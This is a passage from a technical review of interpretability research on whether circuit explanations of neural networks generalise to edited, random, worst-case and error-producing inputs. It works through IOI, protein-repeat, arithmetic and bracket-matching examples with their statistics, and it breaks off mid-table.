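| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 (0.90) | Not needed |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 (1.29) | 1.62 (0.77) |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 (2.59) | 0.97 (0.79) |

Nainani and colleagues describe the original circuit as near-perfect on both variants and report that the full network prefers the correct name about 89% of the time on DoubleIO. That figure may not come from counting prompts, because it equals an average margin of 2.1 converted to a probability. The two measures can differ, as they do on ordinary IOI sentences, where a margin of 3.56 converts to 97% but Wang and colleagues counted 99.3%.

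The circuit gets the right answers on the edited prompts, but it does not generalise very well, because it reproduces little of the edits' effect on the network. Going from the original format to DoubleIO lowers the network's average margin by 1.37 and the circuit's by 0.40. Going to TripleIO lowers the network's by 2.26 and slightly raises the circuit's.

### S2 hacking

The reason is how the circuit is run. The published circuit keeps the duplicate token heads and induction heads active only at S2, the second occurrence of the subject (here the second "John"), because the other tokens had little effect on the original prompts. Everything else is set to its average activation. On a DoubleIO prompt, this ablation removes the signal that "Mary" also repeats. The S-inhibition heads receive only the signal that "John" is a duplicate, so they suppress "John" and leave "Mary" as the answer. Nainani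 and colleagues call this S2 hacking.

Whoever runs the circuit has to mark which token is S2, which requires knowing which name is the wrong answer. This adds no information on the original prompts, where only one name repeats, but on DoubleIO it reveals the answer that the network has to compute from the prompt.

The attention patterns support this. In the full network, head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it gives "John" more than twice as much. Nainani and colleagues traced the difference back through induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 to duplicate token head 3.0. Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full network, which may be why the network still does fairly well on these prompts.

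They then looked for the circuit the network uses on the variants. Repeating the original search turned up the same 26 heads and no important new ones. The original circuit lacked connections from the repeated "Mary" into the duplicate token and previous token heads. DoubleIO needed 10 of these on top of the original 110, and TripleIO needed another 10. With these added, the circuit's margin falls by 1.50 on DoubleIO and 2.15 on TripleIO, close to the network's 1.37 and 2.26. The extended circuits still recover less than 80% of the network's margin, but they capture the effect of the edits well. These are differences between averages over separately generated prompts, and the match on individual prompts could be worse.

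Here the circuit still consists of the same heads, but the account of its algorithm, "remove the repeated names", is wrong when two names repeat. A better description is that the heads send a suppression signal for each repeated name, and that the signal against "John" is usually stronger. Knowing which 26 heads make up the circuit would not have been enough to work this out or to predict which name the network would choose.

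Nainani and colleagues report that the heads overlap completely, but the original claim was about heads at particular token positions. By that standard, a duplicate token head working at the second "Mary" is a new part, so the list of heads generalises only if positions are left out.

It is also unclear why the signal against "John" tends to outweigh the signal against "Mary". Both the network and the DoubleIO circuit do better when "Mary" comes first in the prompt. Nainani and colleagues suspect that this is due to previous token head 2.2, which favours whichever name came first. But by the logic of the circuit, favouring "Mary" should strengthen the signal that "Mary" is a duplicate and lower its score, which is the opposite of what happens. They leave the details to future work.

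### Repeats and mutations in proteins

In proteins, mutations provide naturally edited inputs. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds, and many proteins contain a segment that occurs twice. The copies start out identical and diverge as mutations accumulate. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain, so it can use one copy to complete the other. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studied how two such models, ESM-3 (1.4 billion parameters) and ESM-C (600 million), do this.

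They hid one amino acid at a time in one of the copies. In the mutated repeats, up to half the positions differed between the copies. The hidden amino acid always matched its counterpart in the other copy but sat next to a mutation, so copying still gave the right answer even though the surrounding amino acids no longer matched exactly.

| Inputs | ESM-3 accuracy | ESM-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences with an exact repeat | 99.8% | 99.9% |
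| Natural proteins with an exact repeat | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Natural proteins, some amino acids substituted | 79.0% | 79.7% |
| Natural proteins, amino acids also inserted or deleted | 42.9% | 48.1% |

Pomerants and colleagues searched for a circuit for each of the first three types. They replaced every amino acid in the intact copy with a common evolutionary substitute and estimated how much each attention head and MLP contributed to the resulting change in the log probability of the correct amino acid. They then added components to the circuit in order of importance until it recovered 85% of that change with everything else ablated. In ESM-3, this took about 14% of the components for exact repeats and 17% for mutated ones.

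The most important causal test here is to run each circuit on the other types of input. The circuit for mutated repeats did at least as well on exact repeats as the circuits found on those inputs, but the circuits for exact repeats did not fully recover performance on mutated ones. In ESM-3 this could be because the circuit for mutated repeats is larger, but the same pattern appears in ESM-C, where all three circuits contain about 25% of the components. The networks seem to handle exact repeats with part of the machinery they need for mutated ones, so a researcher who had studied only exact repeats would have missed the rest.

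The circuit that Pomerants and colleagues found for mutated repeats in ESM-3 consistently includes 149 of the model's 1,152 attention heads. Ninety-nine of these attend to positions a fixed distance away, 43 favour particular amino acids, and the remaining seven are induction heads, which attend from the hidden position to its counterpart in the other copy. The circuit also includes nearly all the MLPs, but keeping about 3% of the neurons in each preserved most of the circuit's performance. Many of those neurons respond to one amino acid, or to a group of amino acids that often replace one another in evolution.

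They infer a three-stage process from this. First, the fixed-distance heads and the neurons for similar amino acids build a description of each position's surroundings. The induction heads then use this description to find the position's counterpart in the other copy and reproduce its amino acid. Finally, late MLPs adjust the probabilities. Recognising similar amino acids would explain how the network can line up two copies that no longer match exactly, since matching only identical letters would work less well.

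As a control, they damaged a different stretch of the protein, equally far from the hidden amino acid but on the other side. This did much less harm than damaging the second copy, so the network was not merely reacting to nearby damage.

In another experiment, Pomerants and colleagues started with exact repeats and mutated more and more of one copy, always leaving the hidden amino acid's counterpart unchanged, and estimated how much the induction heads contributed. The contribution held steady or rose at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came when 30–40% of the positions had changed for repeats of length 10, around 70% for length 20, and 75–80% for length 30.

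In each case, about six or seven amino acids still match when the drop comes, even though the percentages differ. That suggests the induction heads need a minimum number of matches, whatever the length of the repeat. This is only a guess, because it rests on 40 proteins at each length and thresholds read off a curve. An easy test would be to use repeats of length 40, where the drop should come when roughly 83–85% of the positions have changed.

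The analysis covers only sequences on which the models did well, so it does not directly describe their failures. Those failures are concentrated in short repeats with many mutations, where the induction heads also contribute less. The analysis also does not cover insertions and deletions, proteins with more than two copies, or repeats that exist only in the protein's three-dimensional structure. The identification of neurons is less certain than that of heads. Of the 9,461 neurons that appeared in any of five searches on ESM-3, only 3,394 appeared in at least four. It is still unclear why some neurons that are active inside repeats work against the correct answer.

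### Whether one circuit serves every subtask

The tests so far take a circuit found on one kind of input and run it on another. An alternative is to find a circuit separately for each kind and compare them. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, does this without ever deciding which connections are in the circuit and which are out. Each connection *e* gets a score for its importance,

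*c*(*e*) = average of [*L*(network with *e* ablated) − *L*(network)],

where *L* measures performance on the subtask. Ranking all the connections by this score gives one list per subtask. The similarity of two subtasks is the rank correlation between their lists (Spearman's ρ), which is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the lists are unrelated. Circuit stability is the average similarity over pairs of subtasks. If there are several reasonable ways to divide up the task, the lowest average counts.

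Sun applied this to addition in gemma-2-2b, a two-billion-parameter Google model. The two numbers each had one to eight digits, and each combination of lengths was a separate subtask. At a similarity threshold of 0.4, all 64 subtasks were linked into a single family. At 0.6 they split into about five, with separate families for problems where the first number is longer and problems where the second is longer. Whether one circuit can be said to serve the whole task therefore depends on how similar two rankings must be to count as the same.

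Swapping the numbers in an addition should never change the answer. The split between families suggests that gemma-2-2b handles the two orders differently, and its accuracy also differs between them. It solves 70% of problems with a six-digit number followed by a two-digit one, and 47% with the order reversed. Adding one digit can also reduce accuracy sharply, from 67% for two six-digit numbers to 22% when the second has seven digits. Sun places the problems with a seven-digit second number in a different family.

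The relationship is far from exact. Sun describes problems with one and eight digits as also falling into different families depending on the order, yet accuracy is 71% in one order and 69% in the other. It is also hard to tell cause from effect, and Sun suggests only a potential causal link. When a network nearly always fails on a subtask, ablating a connection can disrupt little correct behaviour, so the connection's importance scores may be noisy, and that alone could make the correlation low.

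High stability is not always desirable either, so a researcher has to know what an edit does to the task before deciding whether the circuit should change. Sun's second case is phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with a reported 1.3 billion parameters, evaluating logical expressions. Parentheses don't change the answer in an expression with only "not" and a truth value, but phi-1.5 used measurably different circuits with and without them, and adding them cut its performance by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer. For example, "not True and False" is false, while "not (True and False)" is true. Using different circuits is reasonable there, and phi-1.5's performance was also more consistent.

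*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) extends the idea to individual problems. It finds the circuit on problems written with numerals, which models do well on, and measures how strongly the same circuit is active when the problem is written in words. Models almost always failed when the numeral circuit was not active, and sometimes failed even when it was. An inactive circuit is therefore a more reliable sign of a wrong answer than an active one is of a right answer.

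None of these measures compares algorithms. Two networks of connections can carry out the same procedure, and Sun's score would count them as different.

### When an edit changes the task

Suppose a researcher replaces the second "John" with "Peter", so that the sentence becomes "When Mary and John went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". Either Mary or John could now be the recipient. If the network answers "John", counting that as an error would confuse a change in the task with a failure to generalise. Accuracy is no longer a meaningful measure here, but the researcher can still compare the network with the circuit, because that comparison doesn't require a correct answer.

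The correct answer for an edited input can be easy to get wrong. To show that parentheses matter, Sun contrasts "(not False) and True" with the same expression without parentheses, but both are true under the usual convention that "not" applies before "and". Parentheses can change the answer, as in the earlier example, but they don't here. It is safest to work out the correct answer again for every edited input instead of relying on a rule about the type of edit.

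When mutations have changed half of the amino acids in a short protein repeat, it isn't clear that a good model should still copy from one occurrence of the repeat to the other. Pomerants and colleagues found that ESM-3 was right only 45% of the time on repeats of up to ten amino acids with 25–50% of them substituted. Some of the errors may come from a weak mechanism, and others from sequences that give too little evidence to justify copying.

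### When an edit changes several things at once

Inserting "Mary was happy" adds a second "Mary", but it also makes the prompt longer, puts a name closer to the end, and increases the distance between the two occurrences of "John". That distance could matter by itself, because the S-inhibition heads appear to use it. Wang and colleagues' control, which inserted a sentence about John, also lengthens the prompt, so the difference between the two margins (3.64 with the extra "John" and 1.23 with the extra "Mary") is better evidence about repetition than the drop from the unedited sentences. A third version that inserts a sentence with no name, such as "It was a warm day", would show the effect of the insertion alone.

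Insertions cause this problem more often than other edits because they move everything that follows. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports experiments that inserted, deleted or replaced between 5% and 30% of the tokens in a prompt. Insertions usually did the most damage at any given rate. The paper attributes this to the shift in all later attention patterns, but the inserted token was also unknown to the model, so the comparison does not separate the two effects.

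Even replacing a word can shift the text after it if the new word has more tokens than the old one. Wang and colleagues avoided this by using only names, places and objects that are each one token. The protein results in the table above have a similar weakness. The proteins with insertions and deletions also contained substitutions, so the insertions and deletions may not have caused the whole fall to 42.9%.

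### When the result decides which edits count

If a network changes its answer on 5% of harmless edits for reasons unrelated to the explanation, a researcher who tries 20 independent edits has a 64% chance of finding at least one that changes the answer. If the researcher reports only that edit, it looks like a discovery. A researcher can just as easily select in the opposite direction, by keeping the edits on which the circuit agrees with the network and describing the rest as a different task.

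Selection can also happen before the test. Pomerants and colleagues kept natural mutated repeats only if the model got more than 80% of the eligible positions right and damaging the other copy changed its prediction. This makes sense for studying how the network succeeds, but the resulting scores don't measure how well the circuit describes the network on mutated repeats in general. Filtering for correct answers could also remove about a fifth of the IOI data, since *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small is 79.7% accurate on its IOI prompts.

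Researchers can avoid this problem by writing down the edits, the predicted effect of each and the rule for excluding inputs before running anything, and then reporting every edit on the list. Exploring is still worthwhile if they test whatever they find on new edits. For example, after seeing the DoubleIO results, they could revise the IOI algorithm to say that it suppresses every repeated name, and suppresses the repeated subject more. DoubleIO can't test this revision, because the revision was made to fit it. A fair test would use edits that played no part in the revision, such as adding a third person whose name also repeats, and the researchers would write down the network's expected margin before running it.

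## Testing with random inputs, worst cases and the model's own errors

Every edit in the last section came from someone's idea of what might matter. Random inputs don't depend on such ideas, and they break regularities in natural data that an explanation may rely on without its author noticing. Drawing the two numbers independently showed that the account of the max network was false, because it held only when *b* was at least as large as the other number.

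Text contains many regularities that a network can learn, such as "York" often following "New". A network that continues "New York is expensive, but New" with "York" may be using that regularity, or it may be copying from earlier in the sentence. If randomly chosen words replace "New" and "York", only copying gives the right answer.

### What random inputs leave open

Random inputs have regularities that come from whatever generates them. When Redwood tested its parenthesis checker on random strings, the wrong feature and the right one nearly always agreed. Completely random inputs also rarely contain the structure that a mechanism responds to. If you draw 21 words at random from a list of 703, the chance that some run of five words occurs twice is less than one in a trillion. So researchers usually keep the structure and randomise the content.

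A network may have no stable behaviour on random inputs, because training it to predict real text does little to constrain its output on inputs unlike any text. If an explanation fails to match the network on such inputs, all its claims may still be true. A researcher should therefore check that the network still performs the task on random inputs before using them to test an explanation.

### One copying task and 75 circuits

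*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used a task that combines random words with a fixed structure. Each prompt has a five-word opening, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the same opening again. The network should predict the target word.

They gave this task to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often each word occurs in it. They made four bands of words, from low to very high frequency, each with 703 lowercase words and the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition drew from all four bands in proportion to frequency. Only the familiarity of the words differs between conditions.

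The four larger models were right at least 92.9% of the time in every word-frequency band. Pythia-70m was right on 30.1% of the rarest words and 67.0% of the most common, so there is much less successful copying for its circuits to explain. In another variant, where the target came before the opening instead of after it, accuracy was 0%, so there was no behaviour to find a circuit for.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found the circuits with ACDC, an automated search that starts with the full network and removes a connection if resampling it changes the output by less than a set threshold. They ran it three times per condition and model, with fresh prompts each time, and got 75 circuits. The table gives the average overlap between pairs of circuits (the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either) and how well circuits transferred between the two lower and the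 two higher bands.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Rarer-word circuits on common words | Common-word circuits on rarer words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 92.1% | 71.7% |

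In the largest model, circuits from the same band have an overlap of only 0.39, close to the 0.37 for circuits from different bands, so most of the difference between circuits comes from the search and the particular prompts. With only one search per band, there would be no same-band comparison, and the low overlap between bands could be mistaken for evidence that the network handles rare and common words differently.

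Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences affect what the circuits do. In Pythia-1.4b, the connections common to all five conditions (the common core) keep only 13.7% of the full circuits' accuracy. Adding one band's other connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and 73.3 on the others. Across the five models, between 81% and 97% of the gain carried over to the other bands. They describe the added connections as unique to one band, but in every model the gain equals the whole gap between the common core and the full circuit. They therefore probably added everything outside the core, including connections that several bands share, which makes the high carry-over less surprising. The connections found in at least three of the five conditions close at least 99% of that gap in the four larger models, and this result is easier to interpret.

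They also took the residual stream at the end of one prompt and inserted it into a prompt from another band. In the larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, almost the same rate as when both prompts came from the same band. The swap worked best in late layers, where the vector may already hold the answer. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the answer has the same format in every band than that the network finds it in the same way.

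A finding of no difference is convincing only if the method can detect one. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue calls for copying from the prompt, and another for an answer from a memorised table. Six learned both rules, and direct ablation confirmed that they used separate components for them. The circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. The gain from adding one rule's connections did not carry over to the other rule.

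This is good evidence that the Pythia models use one copying mechanism for rare and common words, but the test has two limits. It could not reliably detect advantages smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It also treated each connection as the same at every token position, so it would miss the kind of difference that made the IOI circuit fail on DoubleIO, where the circuit did not include its heads at new positions.

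Even if there is one mechanism, a single circuit may not capture enough of it. Circuits that ACDC found on common words in Pythia-1.4b got only 71.7% right on rarer words, where the full network got at least 92.9%. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words are larger and include most of the connections in the circuits for common words. On a second task, making verbs agree with their subjects, the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and transfer was better in the other direction in four of the five models. Whatever the cause, 71.7% is a failure to generalise for anyone who wants to rely on the smaller circuit. Running the search several times and keeping the connections that most runs select raised accuracy by only about five points.

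The scoring must also keep active only the connections that the search selected. Many studies instead keep all of a selected component's outgoing connections active. This looser scoring raised the common core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, enough to make a very incomplete circuit look nearly complete.

### The inputs on which a circuit does worst

A circuit can have a high average score and still fail badly on a small share of inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for such inputs for three published circuits: the IOI circuit, the docstring circuit (which names the next undescribed argument of a Python function), and a greater-than circuit (which completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year).

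For each task they drew 1,000 prompts and 1,000 patch inputs, which supply the replacement activations for resampling ablation. They then computed the KL divergence between the network's output and the circuit's for all one million pairs of prompt and patch input.

| Circuit | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 5.12 | 7.99 | 9.25 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
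| Docstring | 3.91 | 3.66 | 6.66 | 8.03 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 2.07 | 3.77 | 4.23 | 4.63 | 5.31 |

The worst IOI prompt is an ordinary one: "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The network's answer is "Tiffany" and the circuit's is "them". In the patch sentence, Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink, so "them" would be a natural answer. The ablated components seem to pass on that information, so components outside the circuit can strongly affect the answer.

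Six of the ten worst IOI pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that some components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. They report further evidence for this, but the ten pairs are weak support. The four pairs with a kiss all use the same sentence about Erica and Justin and differ only in the patch sentence, and three of the six distinct prompts involve a basketball. In all ten pairs, the recipient has a name usually given to women, while the patch sentence contains only names usually given to men. Gender is therefore at least as plausible an explanation as romance. Changing "kiss" to "drink" while keeping the names, and then changing the names while keeping "kiss", would help separate the two.

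The docstring circuit's failures have a clearer pattern. Seven of its ten worst pairs share one patch input, a function with an argument called "file", and the circuit often answers "file" even though the word does not appear in the prompt. The greater-than circuit does best, and its top answer matches the network's even on its ten worst pairs. In those pairs, the prompt has a year late in its century, such as 1694, which allows few answers, while the patch input has a year ending in 01, which allows nearly all of them.

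The average divergence depends heavily on how prompts are paired with patch inputs. Previous tests of the IOI circuit used patch sentences with the same place and object as the prompt. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did the same, the mean divergence fell from 5.15 to 0.59 for IOI and from 2.09 to 0.08 for greater-than. But the worst IOI pair was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean, and on the worst pairs the circuit confidently repeated the subject or took a name from the patch sentence.

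The absolute scores may be unreliable. In two of the ten worst IOI pairs, the circuit's listed top answer is the same as the network's, yet the KL divergence is above 13. GPT-2 small chooses among 50,257 tokens, so the circuit's top answer always has a probability of at least 1/50,257. If the network is almost certain of that answer, the divergence can't be much more than ln 50,257, or about 10.8, so the scores and the listed answers can't both be right for those pairs. In the other eight, the circuit's listed top answer is "them" and the network's is the recipient's name. If the listed answers are correct, that difference is enough to show a failure.

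### How many samples a bound needs

Suppose a researcher wants to say that at least 99% of inputs have a divergence below some value. The true 99th percentile is unknown, but each independent sample has a 99% chance of falling below it. The chance that all *n* samples do so is

0.99^*n*.

For 95% confidence that at least one sample reaches the percentile, this has to be at most 0.05, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

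which rounds up to 299. The highest divergence among 299 samples is then an upper bound for the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. The same calculation works for yes-or-no results. If the circuit and the network agree on all 299 inputs, the researcher can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 1% of inputs.

The formula in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* is more general. It takes the *k*-th smallest of *n* samples as the bound for percentile *p*, where *k* is (*p* + ε)*n* rounded up and ε is a safety margin. This bound holds if fewer than *k* samples fall below the true percentile, which has probability

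P(Binomial(*n*, *p*) ≤ *k* − 1).

If *k* = *n*, the bound is the sample maximum and the probability becomes 1 − *p*^*n*, as in the simple derivation. For the 95th percentile with ε = 0.04, the paper's table gives 59 samples at 95% confidence. Since 0.99 × 59 = 58.41 rounds up to 59, the bound is again the maximum, and 0.95^59 is about 0.048, just below the 0.05 allowed at 95% confidence.

Using the maximum as the bound requires the fewest samples, but one extreme value can put it far above the percentile. With ε = 0.005, bounding the 99th percentile requires 1,049 samples, and the bound is the sixth-highest value, which is usually closer to the true percentile than the maximum is.

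Both calculations require independent samples. The million pairs in the table above are not independent because each prompt appears in 1,000 of them, which is how one sentence about Erica and Justin could appear in four of the ten worst pairs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest conservatively counting the pairs as 1,000 samples, which gives 93.4% confidence for the 99th percentile with ε = 0.005.

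The bound covers only the distribution the samples come from. The false account of the max network would pass on any number of pairs in which *b* is at least as large as *a*. The IOI prompts use only eight objects, so testing more of them won't show what happens with a ninth. The bound also doesn't help if someone searches for inputs on which the circuit fails, because the search can pick inputs from the worst 1% every time.

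### The network's own errors

A circuit account can also meet a 1% bound while missing every mistake the network makes. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 IOI test prompts, or 0.88%. An account that always predicts the correct name would therefore satisfy the bound. A sample of 299 prompts contains two or three errors on average, and collecting 299 errors takes about 34,000 prompts.

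Zhang and colleagues therefore scored circuits separately on prompts the network got right and prompts it got wrong. A circuit reproduces an error only if it gives the same wrong answer. They compared the published circuits with circuits from three automated methods: ACDC; EAP-IG, which ranks connections by their estimated importance; and Edge Pruning, which learns which connections to keep.

| Circuit | Correct answers reproduced, mean ablation | Errors reproduced, mean ablation | Correct answers reproduced, resampling | Errors reproduced, resampling |
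|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, published | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| IOI, ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| IOI, EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |
| Docstring, published | 77.1% | 35.8% | 47.2% | 38.9% |
| Docstring, ACDC | 67.7% | 53.3% | 71.7% | 56.3% |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 65.6% | 69.4% | 66.3% | 66.3% |

The IOI test has only two possible answers, so random guessing would reproduce half the network's errors. Most of the circuits do much worse than that because they favor the correct name even when the network doesn't. The best result, 51.4%, is barely better than chance and comes from a circuit with 6,498 connections, about 16 times as many as the ACDC circuit. The docstring test has 14 possible answers, so guessing would reproduce only about 7% of errors, and the circuits for that test clearly capture something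 about the network's mistakes. But a small gap between the two scores doesn't always mean that a circuit is more accurate. For the published docstring circuit, resampling narrows the gap mainly by making the circuit worse on the prompts that the network gets right.

One possible explanation is that the examples used in the search contain too few errors. Zhang and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice science questions with Gemma-2 2B, a Google model that got 38.4% of the search questions wrong. A circuit with 1% of the connections still reproduced only 54.4% of the model's errors, compared with 80.3% of its correct answers. In a separate IOI experiment, they gave errors half the total weight in the search. This raised the share of errors reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered the share of correct answers reproduced from 98.7% to 91.0%.

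Another possibility is that errors are close calls, which any small disturbance can flip. Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that had similar margins, and this removed the gap in some settings. For Llama-3.1 8B on the harder science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers, but only 46.7% of those with margins similar to the errors, compared with 54.9% of the errors themselves. On IOI the gap remained. The published circuit under mean ablation reproduced 94.9% of the matched correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. Close calls therefore explain some of the failures on science questions but little of the failure on IOI.

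The missing parts of the IOI circuit explain more of the model's errors. On 26,000 prompts, the larger circuit from the first section, with its 63 added combinations of head and position, reproduced 137 more errors than the original but lost 106 correct answers, so overall agreement rose only from about 98.6% to 98.7%. The added heads do more than make the circuit wrong more often. The larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, while shifting the original circuit's scores towards the repeated name until it lost as many correct answers reproduced only 20.4%.

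Zhang and colleagues traced how these heads produce the 137 errors. Some of the heads read the object, such as "bone" in "gave a bone to", and change what the S-inhibition heads pass on, so that the name movers copy the repeated name. Inserting only the changed S-inhibition signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. Replacing the information that the added heads took from the object with information from the same prompt with "snack" as the object restored the correct name in 107 cases. Holding the S-inhibition signal fixed removed 68 of those corrections. A second route, which changes how later heads retrieve the correct name, reproduced 35 of the errors by itself.

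The published three-step algorithm doesn't mention the object, so it can't explain these errors. The result also somewhat supports the idea that the object matters in uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's worst cases, although Zhang and colleagues did not identify which property of the object is responsible. They traced only errors that the larger circuit recovers, and about a quarter of the network's errors remain unexplained.

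### Predicting errors with a retrained network

Adding components makes a circuit harder to study. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, instead retrains the network until a small circuit is enough. Each round ranks the connections, cuts the weakest, and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, so that the remaining connections reproduce the original network's output. The procedure undoes the cut if task accuracy or general text prediction gets more than about 5% worse. Across four tasks and eight models, the condensed circuit was smaller than the one EAP-IG found in the unmodified network in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average.

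Senthil Kumar also tested whether the condensed circuits could predict the original network's errors, treating a small margin for the correct answer in the circuit's output as a warning. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a stronger warning than a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing scores 0.5. The condensed circuits had a median score of 0.894, against 0.645 for circuits of equal size from the unmodified network, and did better in 10 of 11 cases. All 11 cases involve verb agreement or repeated sequences. The test excluded IOI because the network made too few errors on it, and the docstring task because it had no single wrong answer to compare with the correct one.

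Requiring equal size puts circuits from unmodified networks at a disadvantage, because they may no longer perform the task after such a large cut. When Senthil Kumar let these circuits be as large as they needed to be, their median score was 0.981. Four of the 11 contained every connection in the network, so their perfect scores are uninformative. But the other seven also scored higher than the condensed circuits, with 1.3 to 500 times as many connections.

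The main caveat is that condensation changes the network being explained. The adapter learns to imitate the original network's outputs, and a separate model trained to do this could also predict the original's errors while working quite differently inside. There is some evidence that the condensed circuits resemble the original network's. They choose the same answer as the original network on a median of 96.5% of test examples, and most of their connections already ranked highly in the original. On IOI in GPT-2 small, 17 of the condensed circuit's 24 heads also belong to the published circuit. But as Senthil Kumar acknowledges, the same connections may perform a different computation once the weights have changed.

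## Compressing the model to a few dimensions

Condensation makes a circuit smaller by cutting connections, but a researcher can instead keep every connection and simplify the activations. Each attention head in GPT-2 small works with vectors of 64 numbers, which are too many dimensions to visualize. If most of the variation lies along two or three directions, the researcher can plot those and try to work out what they represent. The resulting explanation describes a simplified proxy for the network, so it helps to check whether the two still agree on new inputs.

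### How the simplification works

The standard method is principal component analysis (PCA):

1. Run the network on a sample of inputs and collect one component's activations, each a vector **x** of *d* numbers.
2. Subtract the average vector **μ** and find the direction along which the activations vary most. Then find the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on.
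3. Keep the top *k* directions as the columns of a matrix V_k.
4. Run the network on new inputs, replacing each activation with its projection

**x̂** = **μ** + V_k V_kᵀ (**x** − **μ**).

Multiplying by V_kᵀ gives *k* coordinates, and multiplying by V_k turns them back into a vector of the original size, so that the rest of the network can use it. When *k* = *d*, the projection leaves the original vector unchanged.

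Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the usual way to find these directions. It writes the table of collected activations, one per row, as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are the directions and Σ holds a singular value σ for each, in decreasing order. With the average subtracted first, SVD gives the same directions as PCA, and the share of variance kept is

(σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_d²).

Clustering is the other common simplification. The *k*-means algorithm sorts the collected activations into *k* groups, and the proxy replaces each new activation with the centre of the nearest group. This reduces a head to a finite list of cases, such as "queries in group 3 attend to keys in group 5". The proxy still replaces an activation unlike any in the sample with the nearest centre, however far away.

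Both methods depend on the sample. In the max example, the correction unit has no variance on the familiar pairs, so PCA can drop it and still keep 100% of the variance.

### A worked example

An attention head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it can attend to. It scores each key by its dot product with the query, and the highest score gets the most attention. Suppose the query is (1, 1) and the proxy keeps only the first coordinate:

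| Keys | A | B | Full scores | Projected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (3, 0.1) | (1, −0.1) | A 3.1, B 0.9 | A 3, B 1 |
| New | (2, 3) | (2.5, −1) | A 5, B 1.5 | A 2, B 2.5 |

On the familiar keys, the head and the proxy both select A by similar margins. On the new keys, the head still selects A, but the proxy selects B. The head was adding the second coordinate all along, but on the familiar keys that coordinate was too small to matter.

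The first coordinate accounts for 99% of the variance in the familiar keys but only 1.5% in the new ones. A researcher could measure this drop without looking at which keys the head selects, so it is a warning sign that is easy to check.

A proxy that keeps most of the variance can still fail on familiar inputs. With the query (1, −20), the full scores for the familiar keys are 1 for A and 3 for B, but A still scores higher in the proxy. The proxy ranks the keys wrongly despite keeping 99% of their variance, because the query gives a large weight to the coordinate that varies least. Finding the directions from queries and keys together reduces this risk, since large query entries then also affect which directions are kept.

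### Proxies for a bracket-matching network

Friedman and colleagues tested these simplifications on the bracket task from the first section. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 balanced sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. Each layer had one attention head and one MLP, and activations had 32 dimensions. They scored only closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets.

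Other researchers had already written a two-layer algorithm for this task by hand. The first layer computes the nesting depth at each position by counting opening brackets and subtracting closing ones. The second layer finds the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. After "([]", for example, the depth is 1, and the most recent opening bracket at that depth is "(", so the only closing bracket that fits is ")".

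Low-dimensional plots suggested that the trained networks did something similar. In the second layer, the direction of a key or query encoded depth and its length encoded position. Another component encoded whether the depth was odd or even. An explanation based on these plots would look complete, so Friedman and colleagues built the proxy models it implies and ran them.

Three methods simplify the second attention head. Two use keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences. One of these projects the vectors onto the top SVD directions, and the other replaces each vector with its nearest cluster centre. The third method, one-hot attention, gives all the attention to the highest-scoring position and needs no sample. The evaluation compared each simplified model's predictions with the original network's and measured how far its attention pattern diverged from the original, using test sets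 of 20,000 sequences each.

| Test sequences | What is new | Network's accuracy | SVD proxy | One-hot proxy |
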